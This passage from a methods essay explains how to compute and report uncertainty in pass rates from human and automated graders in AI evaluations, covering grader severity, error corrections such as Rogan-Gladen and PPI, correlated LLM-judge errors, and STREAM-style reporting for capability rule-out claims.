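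The table shows the effect of applying half-normal priors of different scales to the crossed version. The calculation weights each possible severity by its prior and by how well it explains a 12-point gap, then averages the resulting distributions of the pass rate.

| Scale of the prior for severity (points) | 95% interval for the pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2.4 | 51% to 69% |
| 5 | 48% to 72% |
| 10 | 43% to 77% |
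| 20 | 33% to 87% |

Every row uses the same 400 grades. A scale of 10 means a 68% chance, before seeing any grades, that severity is below 10 points. This seems reasonable for expert judgement without a detailed rubric. The evaluator should state the prior, explain where it came from and show at least one alternative. The choice of prior would matter much less with 20 graders.

A Bayesian model also needs technical checks, because the sampling can fail without an obvious error. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of samples and compare them. A measure called $\hat R$ should be close to 1, which indicates that the chains agree, and the software should report few or no "divergences" (failed steps). These checks only test whether the software has calculated the posterior properly, so a model with a poorly chosen prior can still pass them.

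### Recomputing the rate for each grader

The simplest check, which doesn't require fitting a model, is to calculate the pass rate and its binomial interval separately for each grader. For the crossed version, the Wilson interval is 59% to 72% for A and 47% to 61% for B. These intervals show that the choice of grader matters, but the range from 47% to 72% isn't a confidence interval, because a third grader's pass rate could easily fall outside it.

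With more graders, an evaluator can leave out one at a time and recalculate. *FLUID* also used this check, and its main comparison came out the same way whichever of the three raters was left out. The check is good at finding a conclusion that depends on one person, but small changes don't prove that graders differ little in severity. If one of eight graders passes 14 points more than the others, leaving that person out lowers the average by less than 2 points. The jackknife, a standard formula, allows for this by scaling up the changes. For A and B, it gives a standard error of 6.0 points from the recalculated rates of 54% and 66%, the same as the corrected cluster method gave for split grading.

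### Rubin's rule and the nine-rater study

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) combines results from raters who disagreed far more than A and B. The raters were nine AI models from three companies, which judged how much generative AI could help with 44 work tasks in 25 groups of occupations. The paper also combines their ratings with British surveys of what workers do. The models mostly agreed on which jobs were more exposed to AI, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of jobs scoring above 0.5, which resembles a pass rate based on a pass mark, ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model.

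Henseke and colleagues calculated every result nine times, once with each model's ratings. They reported the range and a combined estimate, whose variance came from a rule that Donald Rubin developed for missing data. A researcher fills in the missing values several times, analyses each completed dataset and combines the results. With $m$ results, the total variance is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B,$$

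where $W$ is the average sampling variance within each analysis and $B$ is the variance between their estimates.

For graders A and B in the crossed version, $W$ is 11.8 squared points and $B$ is 72, so $T$ is $11.8 + 1.5 \times 72 \approx 120$ and the standard error is 10.9 points. This is well above 6.6 because Rubin's rule doesn't divide the disagreement by the number of graders. The rule was designed for missing data, where filling in the gaps more times can't recover the lost information, whereas averaging more graders does reduce the effect of severity. The 10.9 points are therefore closer to the uncertainty about what one more grader would report than to the uncertainty about the pool's average.

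Henseke and colleagues call their use of the formula heuristic because the nine models are neither filled-in datasets nor a random sample from a defined population. The interval therefore has no formal coverage, meaning nobody can say how often such intervals would contain the true value across all possible raters. It also leaves out any error that all the raters share.

They find the rule useful for showing how much of the variance comes from the raters. In their estimate of how pay changed in exposed occupations, the raters accounted for about 5% of the variance, and the estimate was negative with all nine raters. In their estimate for job vacancies, the raters' share was 92%, and it rose to 98% when they allowed for the possibility of remote work. In that last analysis, the estimate was significantly positive with seven raters and slightly negative with the other two. For A and B, the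 share would be 90%, so an evaluator using this rule should report the 66% and the 54% next to the combined 60%.

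## Correcting a pass rate for grading errors

The wider intervals for the 60% pass rate are still centred at or near 60%, which is too high if graders wrongly pass more responses than they wrongly fail. Such an interval may include the correct rate, but it also includes values above 60%, which are even further from the correct rate.

Grading errors distort a pass rate substantially when few responses should pass. Suppose a reference panel would pass 5% of a model's responses, and the evaluator's graders match the panel's verdict 90% of the time, on good and bad responses alike. Of 200 responses, the graders pass 9 of the 10 that should pass and 19 of the 190 that should fail. The observed pass rate is 28 out of 200, or 14%, and about two thirds of the passes are mistakes. The Wilson interval runs from 9.9% to 19.5%, which excludes the panel's 5%.

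### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows how often graders make each kind of mistake can work backwards. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly passing responses that a grader passes. Specificity, $q_0$, is the share of truly failing responses that the grader fails. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, a randomly chosen response is a correct pass with probability $\theta q_1$ and a mistaken pass with probability $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The observed pass rate is therefore, on average,

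$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta(q_1+q_0-1).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives $(0.14+0.9-1)/(0.9+0.9-1) = 0.04/0.8 = 5\%$. The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is the grader's pass rate on good responses minus its pass rate on bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

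The same graders would distort a middling pass rate only slightly. An observed 60% corrects to 62.5%, and the 74% that came from randomly flipping one grade in ten corrects to 80%. In general, grading errors raise the observed rate when the true rate is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 50% here, and lower it when the true rate is above that.

Dividing by $J$ also increases the standard error. The observed 14% has a binomial standard error of 2.5 points, which rises to 3.1 after dividing by 0.8. If a few graders share the work, differences in their severity add more variation, which dividing by $J$ also magnifies.

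The 3.1 points also assume that the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, both come from a calibration set, a group of responses that the reference panel has graded as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, build an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. With $n$ test responses and a calibration set of $m_1$ truly passing and $m_0$ truly failing responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

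$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

If the panel checked 100 responses of each kind, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and Lee and colleagues' interval would run from 0% to 14%. Their method adds a few imaginary passes and fails to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples.

More than half of that variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, because nearly all the responses should fail. The sensitivity matters so little that checking only 10 truly passing responses would leave the standard error at about 4.7 points. Checking many more would be laborious, since the panel would have to grade about 2,000 responses to find 100 that deserve to pass.

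### Calibrating an automated grader

Lee and colleagues designed their method for automated graders. People grade a calibration set, and the automated grader marks both that set and a much larger test set. The evaluator then uses the calibration set to correct the automated grader's pass rate on the test set. In simulations with a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90%, 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration responses, the method's 95% intervals contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where false passes and false failures cancelled out.

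They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the automated grader and a random tenth of the comparisons for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the rate from human votes 95% to 99% of the time. But the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so an evaluator could use them to distinguish only models with very different win rates.

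More automated grades don't narrow such an interval much, because they reduce only the first term in the brackets. The people might therefore do better to grade test responses directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. Eight models checked each other's answers, which made 56 pairs. Even with unlimited free automated grades and an ideal choice of calibration responses, the correction needed fewer checked answers than direct grading in only 6 pairs, and in none on a second test with images.

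An automated grader with a high rate of correct verdicts didn't always reduce the number of answers that had to be checked. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many checked answers as direct grading. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed every answer would have been right almost as often. The correction depends on $J$, which would be zero for such a grader.

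Other methods use the calibration set more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the automated grader's pass rate on the test set and subtracts the amount by which the grader overstated the pass rate on the calibration set. A version called PPI++ also adjusts the weight of the automated grades. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples if the calibration responses are a random subset. Their formulas give the standard errors below for 10,000 automated grades, 200 panel grades, and 90% sensitivity and specificity.

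| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 5% (points) | Standard error at a true rate of 50% (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The panel's 200 grades alone | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| PPI | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.3 | 2.2 |

At a true rate of 5%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would give a less precise estimate from 10,200 grades than the panel's 200 grades would give alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving the automated grades little weight.

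The Rogan-Gladen correction is safer when the calibration set isn't a random subset. An evaluator studying rare passes might build a set that is half passes and half fails. The 90% grader's two kinds of mistake would cancel in that set, so PPI would subtract nothing and leave the pass rate at 14%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5%, because it uses separate error rates for passes and fails. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a different way of matching automated scores to human labels, found the same trade-off. Its method gave intervals nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen's, but its estimates were off by 14 points when the calibration set had 30% or 70% passes and the test set had a different share. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 1 point.

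### Human disagreement in the calibration set

All these methods treat the calibration labels as correct. In a footnote, Lee and colleagues assume that people either don't disagree or have their disagreements settled by a fixed procedure.

Suppose an automated grader passes 60% of 10,000 new responses, and the evaluator calibrates it on the 200 responses from the crossed version of the example. The automated grader passes 120 of those, including 112 of the 132 that A passed and 100 of the 108 that B passed.

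| Labels taken as correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A's | 84.8% | 88.2% | 66% |
| Grader B's | 92.6% | 78.3% | 54% |

The corrected rates exactly equal A's and B's pass rates. Automated grading has moved the 12-point gap from the test set to the calibration set without shrinking it. The 10,000 automated grades haven't reduced the sampling error either. With A's labels, the standard error is 3.4 points, about the same as for A's 200 grades alone.

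When two people label the calibration set, the standard error still can't fall below the earlier minimum of 5.7 points, however many responses the automated grader marks. An evaluator could use some of the human time saved by automated grading to have more people label the calibration set.

Human labels can also make the automated grader look more accurate than it is if the labellers see its verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, the labelling form showed the grader's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls the labels towards it. The estimated sensitivity and specificity would then be too high, and the correction too small.

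### Without a trusted reference

Sometimes there is no reference panel, and the evaluator has only several graders' marks of the same responses. Dawid and Skene proposed a model for this situation in 1979, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out in a Bayesian form with software. It treats the correct grade of each response as unknown and gives every grader a separate sensitivity and specificity. If $y_{ij}$ is grader $j$'s mark for response $i$, the probability of all the marks for that response is

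$$\theta \prod_j \Pr(y_{ij} \mid \text{pass}) + (1-\theta)\prod_j \Pr(y_{ij} \mid \text{fail}).$$

The software looks for the true pass rate and grader error rates that best fit the patterns of agreement. A grader who often disagrees with the others gets higher estimated error rates, so that grader's marks count for less. This can improve on a majority vote, which weights all graders equally.

Two graders' marks aren't enough to determine the true pass rate. The marks form four patterns whose shares must add up to 100%, so they give only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the true pass rate and two error rates for each grader. For example, the crossed grades of A and B fit a true pass rate of 70% perfectly if neither grader ever passes a bad response and their sensitivities are 94% and 77%. The same grades fit a true pass rate of 50% equally well if neither grader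 ever fails a good response and their specificities are 67% and 91%.

Bayesian software would still return an answer, but it would depend heavily on the priors. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software is equivalent to about eight imaginary grades, 60% of them correct, for each grader and each true category. With three graders, the data provide seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns. The model also needs the assumption that graders are better than chance, because swapping "pass" and "fail" throughout would fit the data equally well.

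Multiplying the probabilities assumes that graders make mistakes independently of one another on responses with the same correct grade. If so, several graders would seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence that they are right. But graders can all miss the same problem. In the earlier example of ten responses that passed because no grader noticed a mistake, the Dawid-Skene model would count all ten as correct passes and overstate every grader's specificity.

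### Correlated judgements by language models

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how badly this assumption can fail. Seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether each of 250 answers agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgements in all. On the 150 answers from the easier part of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgements of one answer was between 0.50 and 0.93, even among answers with the same correct label, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

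The standard binomial model, which assumes that judgements are independent, did poorly on these data. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and part of the benchmark, its 95% intervals for the rate of mistaken passes never contained the value from human labels, and it always underestimated the total error rate. When judgements are strongly correlated, most answers get ten passes or ten fails. If judgements were independent, that much agreement would be most likely when mistakes are rare, so the model estimates too few of them.

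Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model adds one number for the correlation. Each answer gets its own probability of passing, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) whose average depends on whether the answer is truly correct. If the grading model misjudges an answer once, it is then likely to misjudge it again. Zhang and Martinez tested this on simulated data with a true pass rate of 30%, 250 items and ten judgements per item. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true pass rate.

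| Correlation between judgements | Beta-binomial | Binomial | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The beta-binomial model did better wherever there was correlation, but at a correlation of 0.50 its intervals still missed the true rate a quarter of the time. At very high correlations, ten judgements carry little more information than one, and no model can make up for the missing information.

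An evaluator can learn little about human graders from these particular numbers. Asking one language model the same question ten times is most like having one person regrade a response ten times, and ten different people would probably share fewer mistakes. Zhang and Martinez don't claim that their correlations hold even for other tasks or for proprietary models. Their model also uses the same error rates for all ten judgements, whereas people like A and B differ in severity. It generally needs at least five judgements per response, which is more than most human-graded evaluations collect.

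Here too, errors that graders share can be mistaken for accuracy. The correlation of about 0.63 between A's and B's grades doesn't show how large this danger is, because much of the correlation comes from real differences between good and bad responses. Measuring shared errors requires comparing graders on responses whose correct grade is known.

Even a few trusted labels can make an estimated pass rate more accurate. Where the language models were better than chance, revealing the correct label for 10% of the items reduced the average error from 12.2 points to 2.7. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose labelled items with nearly the same share of passes as the full set. They also treated the human labels as correct, although they found some of them hard to settle.

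### When correction does harm

The raw pass rate can be closer to the truth than the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that showed this for disease surveys. If the true rate is 62.5% and graders are right 90% of the time, the raw rate is 2.5 points too low on average. Combined with its standard error of 3.5 points, this bias gives a typical error of 4.3 points. The corrected rate has no such bias, but with 100 calibration responses of each kind, its typical error is 5.1 points. But in the rare-pass example, correction reduces the typical error from 9.3 points to 4.7.

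The correction is very unstable when graders perform near chance. With a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, a true pass rate of 5% would appear as 41%. Since $J$ is 0.2, the correction would multiply the standard error by five, to 17 percentage points for 200 responses. This figure doesn't include any uncertainty in the error rates.

Using error rates measured on another set of responses can be worse, because the resulting interval may be narrow yet miss the true value. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. Two automated graders were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers for Gemma ($J$ of 0.09 and 0.18) than for Qwen (0.38 and 0.53). When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points worse with one grader and 22 points worse with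 the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but one of the resulting intervals ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the gap at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler sensibly recommends comparing $J$ between models before sharing error rates between them, but this check can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

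*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a comparison on 300 items with error rates from a separate audit of 288 rows. The interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points. The researchers note that more audit data would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the audit's error rates apply to the 300 items. Similarly, human graders' specificity measured on an old model's obvious failures may overstate their specificity on a new model's subtler ones.

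The corrected rate can also fall below zero, when the observed rate is lower than the rate of mistaken passes estimated from the calibration set. In the rare-pass example, with 100 calibration responses of each kind, this would happen about one time in seven. In the study of catalogue recommendations, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of that catalogue's four corrected rates were negative. The researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

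Evaluators commonly replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when estimating how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. Its automated grader had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so any observed rate below 3.2% became zero. But with three mistakes in 94, the Wilson interval for the rate of false matches runs from about 1% to 9%, so an observed rate of 5% could be mostly real or entirely false. The researchers accounted for this by resampling the papers and both error rates when computing their intervals. An evaluator who reports a corrected rate of zero should also give the upper end of the interval.

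The correction can't help when a grader never finds what the evaluator is looking for. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an automated grader flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

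## Reporting grader agreement beside the pass rate

An evaluator who has measured agreement and computed a fuller interval still has to decide how much to publish. If a report gives only "60% (53% to 67%)", readers can't tell whether that interval is about right or half as wide as it should be.

### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies to model reports, in which developers describe their safety tests of a new model. Three of the standard's 28 criteria concern human graders. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for giving all or most of the further details.

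| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were, how the evaluator recruited them and any training |
| Process | The content of the instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blinded | The number of independent graders per item, and how disagreements were settled |
| Agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation |

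If no statistic is suitable, for instance because the test has too few questions, the report must say so and describe the disagreements in words.

The minimum requirements are quite weak. A report could earn half a point on each of the first two criteria without revealing that one person graded everything, because only full credit requires the number of graders. It could earn half a point on the third by calling agreement "high" without a figure. Such words have no fixed meaning. Caban describes a paper that called an alpha of 0.585 "decent", although that is below even Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

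The Spearman correlation is also a poor choice to report beside a pass rate, because it measures whether two graders put the responses in the same order. If grader B scored every response one rubric point lower than grader A, the correlation would be 1, but B might pass far fewer responses.

A separate criterion, under model performance, covers statistical uncertainty. It requires at least a suitable measure, such as a confidence interval or standard error, and full credit also requires the number of evaluation runs. The evaluator chooses the measure, and the criterion doesn't require the interval to include differences between graders. The evaluator in the running example could therefore earn full credit for both agreement and uncertainty by reporting a kappa of 0.63, an interval of 53% to 67%, and the number of runs. Readers couldn't work out the wider interval that includes grader differences,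 47% to 73%, from those figures, because the same kappa is compatible with very different gaps in severity between graders.

STREAM's sample text has this problem. It gives an invented model a mean score of 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5% based on ten runs of the whole test. Elsewhere it gives the standard deviation as 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by $\sqrt{10}$ and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, close to the sample's 5.2, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs. If the same people graded all ten runs, their severity would affect every run equally and add nothing to that variation.

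The standard warns that scores from a small number of graders may be unreliable because of individual error or bias. It also permits intervals that cover more sources of variation, and encourages evaluators to explain any unusual measure they choose. It would be enough to add that a report should state which sources its interval covers.

### What developers and researchers report

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, applied the standard to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report for some evaluation, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven.

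The reports often omitted even basic confidence intervals. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. The test asked models to choose from listed answers, so it needed no graders. Google's report, however, left out the human expert scores that the other two included.

Reed and colleagues' discussion focuses on other gaps, especially missing example questions and incomplete details of how developers got the best performance from each model. They address grader agreement only through item-by-item ratings in a spreadsheet published with the paper.

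In one of their case studies, an unexplained choice of method hid a difference between two models. OpenAI's report used a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers required models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A rule for settling disagreements between graders can also change a result, and readers can't take that into account unless the report states the rule.

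Comparing reports with a standard is also a form of human grading. For most evaluations, two of the three researchers rated each criterion independently, then all three discussed the ratings and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. The paper doesn't report how often the first two ratings matched. For the Gemini report, only one person made the initial ratings. STREAM describes an earlier check in which five people scored two reports with a draft of the standard. The wording was clarified afterwards, but STREAM gives no agreement statistic for this check.

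The three model reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are weak evidence about current practice. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026 on the evaluation of AI agents and related subjects. Of these, 26 (47%) gave no measure of agreement between raters, and another five gave only a raw percentage, so 31 papers (56%) lacked a chance-corrected agreement statistic.

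These percentages don't describe the field as a whole. Caban selected the papers to cover nine categories, and he defined three of them by the reporting pattern he expected to find. He was the only human coder, and three language models from different companies coded the same papers independently. The four coders agreed well on which statistic a paper reported (alpha of 0.83) but much less on whether that statistic suited the study's design (0.54). The share of papers they judged to have a wrong, incomplete or missing statistic ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the coder.

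The survey also gives little information about human grading in particular. Caban's coding table records a rater design for only 6 of the 26 papers. The other 20 had no raters or didn't describe them. Some of these, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench, score answers by running software tests. Five are guides, surveys or theoretical papers that involved no rating. The share of human-graded evaluations that leave out agreement could therefore be higher or lower than 47%.

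Caban's best example of good reporting is WebArena Verified, a revised test of web-browsing agents. For each website, one person labeled the tasks and a second relabeled them without seeing the first labels. The developers reported an overall kappa of 0.83, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.85, and a kappa for each website. The labels describe flaws in the tasks, not the quality of an agent's work, but the same details would be useful beside a pass rate.

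Caban wants documentation templates to require an agreement statistic, the threshold the evaluator applied and the reason for choosing that statistic. When an evaluation reports a pass rate, the templates should also require each grader's individual pass rate.

### A reporting template

The table below is a template filled in for the crossed version of the running example. It uses invented details about who A and B are, how they worked and how consistently they graded. Intervals are at the 95% level.

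| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What the pass rate estimates | The share of responses to questions of this kind that an average practising biologist would pass |
| Responses | 200 questions, one response each; no exclusions |
| Graders | Two biologists from different employers, recruited through an open call and trained on responses from outside the test |
| Assignment | Both graded all 200 responses separately, in random order, without knowing which model wrote them |
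| Each grader's pass rate | A: 132 of 200, 66% (59% to 72%). B: 108 of 200, 54% (47% to 61%). Gap: 12 points (6 to 18) |
| Raw agreement | 164 of 200, 82% (76% to 87%) |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Fleiss' kappa 0.625 (0.51 to 0.74) |
| Repeat consistency | 50 hidden repeats per grader; 8 of 100 grades changed (4% to 15%), four in each direction |
| Disputed responses | 36, each counted as half a pass under a rule set in advance. Requiring both graders to pass a response would give 51%; accepting one pass would give 69% |
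| Correction for grading errors | None; no reference panel checked the grades |
| Pass rate | 60% |
| Binomial interval | 53% to 67% |
| Interval including graders | 47% to 73%, assuming a severity of 8 points; 51% to 69% at 5 points and 38% to 82% at 15 points |

The first row determines which interval belongs in the headline. Here the pass rate is meant to describe biologists in general, so the headline should use the interval in the last row. The binomial interval should still appear beside it, because the difference between the two shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the graders.

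The evaluator should also give the source of the 8 points, such as an earlier study, because two graders are too few to estimate severity.

An evaluator who is short of space can publish just the four counts behind the agreement figures: both graders passed 102 responses, A alone passed 30, B alone passed 6 and both failed 62. Readers can use these to calculate each grader's pass rate, the raw agreement, any version of kappa and the effect of each rule for disputes. With more than two graders, a file of individual grades with coded grader identifiers would allow the same calculations.

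Exclusions need a separate entry because they can noticeably change the pass rate. In one of STREAM's sample texts, graders discuss their disagreements and exclude the 7% of responses on which they can't reach consensus. If 60% of the remaining responses passed, the rate for the full set could be between 56% and 63%, depending on how many of the excluded responses deserved to pass.

When an evaluator corrects the pass rate for grading errors, the report should also give the uncorrected rate, along with the grader's sensitivity and specificity and the number of responses used to estimate each. Readers can then see whether the correction depends on only a few labels.

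STREAM counts only information in the model report itself, so a link to a separate paper isn't enough to meet its criteria. The main points fit in a short passage:

> Two biologists independently graded all 200 responses. One passed 66% and the other 54%, and they agreed on 82% (kappa 0.63). We counted each disputed response as half a pass, which gives a pass rate of 60%. The 95% interval is 53% to 67% if it covers only the sampling of responses, and 47% to 73% if it also covers the choice of biologists, assuming pass rates across biologists have a standard deviation of 8 points.

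### Wording for a study with one grader

A study with one grader has no agreement to report, and STREAM's alternative, a description of the disagreements, is impossible too. The evaluator can still be clear about what is missing. If A had been the only grader, the report could read:

> One biologist graded all 200 responses and passed 132 (66%). The 95% binomial interval is 59% to 72%. It does not account for the choice of grader, and we have no data on how other biologists would have graded these responses. If biologists' pass rates on this test had a standard deviation of 3 points, an interval that also accounted for the choice of grader would be 57% to 75%. With a standard deviation of 8 points, it would be 49% to 83%.

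Results from hidden repeats would still be worth reporting, but only as evidence of A's consistency, because a grader who is too lenient in the same way every time would get a perfect consistency score.

### How graders can change a safety decision

Model reports often use test results to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, STREAM requires a report to state which scores would indicate that the capability is present or absent, explain why, and say whether the developer set those ranges before running the test. In its sample text, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. This rule uses only the score, so 59% would qualify however wide its uncertainty interval.

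A more cautious rule would require the whole interval to lie below the threshold. Suppose the 200 questions in the running example test a dangerous capability, and the evaluator has announced that a pass rate below 70% would rule it out. The evaluator would rule out the capability using the binomial interval, which ends at 67%, but not using the interval that accounts for grader disagreement, which ends at 73%.

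Because only the upper end matters here, the evaluator might prefer a one-sided 95% limit, which multiplies the standard error by 1.64 instead of 1.96. The upper limits would then be 66% and 71%, and the conclusions would be the same.

The two calculations give very different risks of false reassurance. If the average biologist would pass 70% of the model's responses, the binomial formula implies that a study of this size would find a pass rate of 60% or less about 0.1% of the time. With two graders and a severity of 8 points, that would happen about 6% of the time.

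The result could also have depended on which grader the evaluator hired. The binomial interval from A's grades alone extends to 72%, which is too high to rule out the capability, while the interval from B's grades ends at 61%, which is low enough to rule it out easily.

The rule for disputes has a similar effect. If a pass from one grader is enough, the pass rate is 69% and its binomial interval extends to 75%. An evaluator might reasonably choose that rule for a dangerous capability, since a protocol may be dangerous even if only one of two experts considers it workable. But the evaluator should choose the rule, the threshold and the type of interval before seeing the grades.

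Failing to rule out a capability doesn't show that the model has it. The fuller interval also includes pass rates as low as 47%, so the result is inconclusive. STREAM's sample text sensibly treats scores above its threshold as some evidence of the capability and calls for further testing.

For the running example, the best further test would use more graders. If five people had each graded 40 of the 200 responses and the pass rate had again been 60%, the upper limit would have been 69.7%, just low enough. This would have required half as many grades as having A and B both grade everything. The 69.7% limit assumes the evaluator already knows that severity is 8 points. If the evaluator had to estimate severity from the same study, about ten graders would be needed to bring the limit below 70%.

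The choice of graders matters less when the threshold comes from human performance. The 60% in STREAM's sample, for example, is what science undergraduates scored. If the same graders mark the students' and the model's answers without knowing which are which, much of the effect of their severity cancels out in the difference between the two scores, as it does when they compare two models. It doesn't cancel out when the threshold is a fixed number such as 70%.

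### Cost, privacy and false precision

Most of the template adds very little work. An evaluator with several graders can calculate each one's pass rate in minutes and state the dispute rule in one sentence. STREAM acknowledges that developers often produce model reports under commercial pressure, and it tries to avoid requirements that would add much work to a rigorous evaluation.

Most of the extra work is in getting second grades. In STREAM's sample text, graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that rate, a second person would need a little over five hours to grade 40 responses and about 27 hours to grade all 200. An evaluator who can't get second grades for all 200 can get them for just the 40. A developer about to release a model on the strength of a rule-out claim has little excuse for not doing at least that much.

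Privacy is a harder problem. STREAM allows a report to omit details that would identify individual graders, but a small field may have only a few people with the right expertise. If a report describes its two graders as virologists at a named institute and shows that one's pass rate was 12 percentage points higher than the other's, their colleagues may guess which was which. Graders who expect this might adjust their standards to avoid standing out, which would make the agreement figures misleading.

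Identifying graders by letter instead of name helps keep them anonymous, and the audiology study published its raters' averages this way. The evaluator should also avoid linking a grader's qualifications to that grader's pass rate. With more graders, the report could give the standard deviation of their pass rates instead of listing each one. For sensitive information in general, STREAM also allows the developer to share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for individual grades. With any of these measures, the report can still state the number of graders and how much their pass rates varied.

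The last objection is that the fuller interval looks more exact than it is, because its limits of 47% and 73% depend on an assumed severity of 8 points. This is a fair criticism of any report that gives the interval without the assumption. But when the pass rate is meant to describe a wider pool of graders, the binomial interval also makes an assumption, that severity is zero, and A and B's grades are strong evidence against it.

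Rounding to whole percentages and showing several severity values, as in the template, makes the uncertainty clearer. When a decision depends on the pass rate, the evaluator can also report the severity at which the conclusion changes, about 5.7 points for the 70% threshold.
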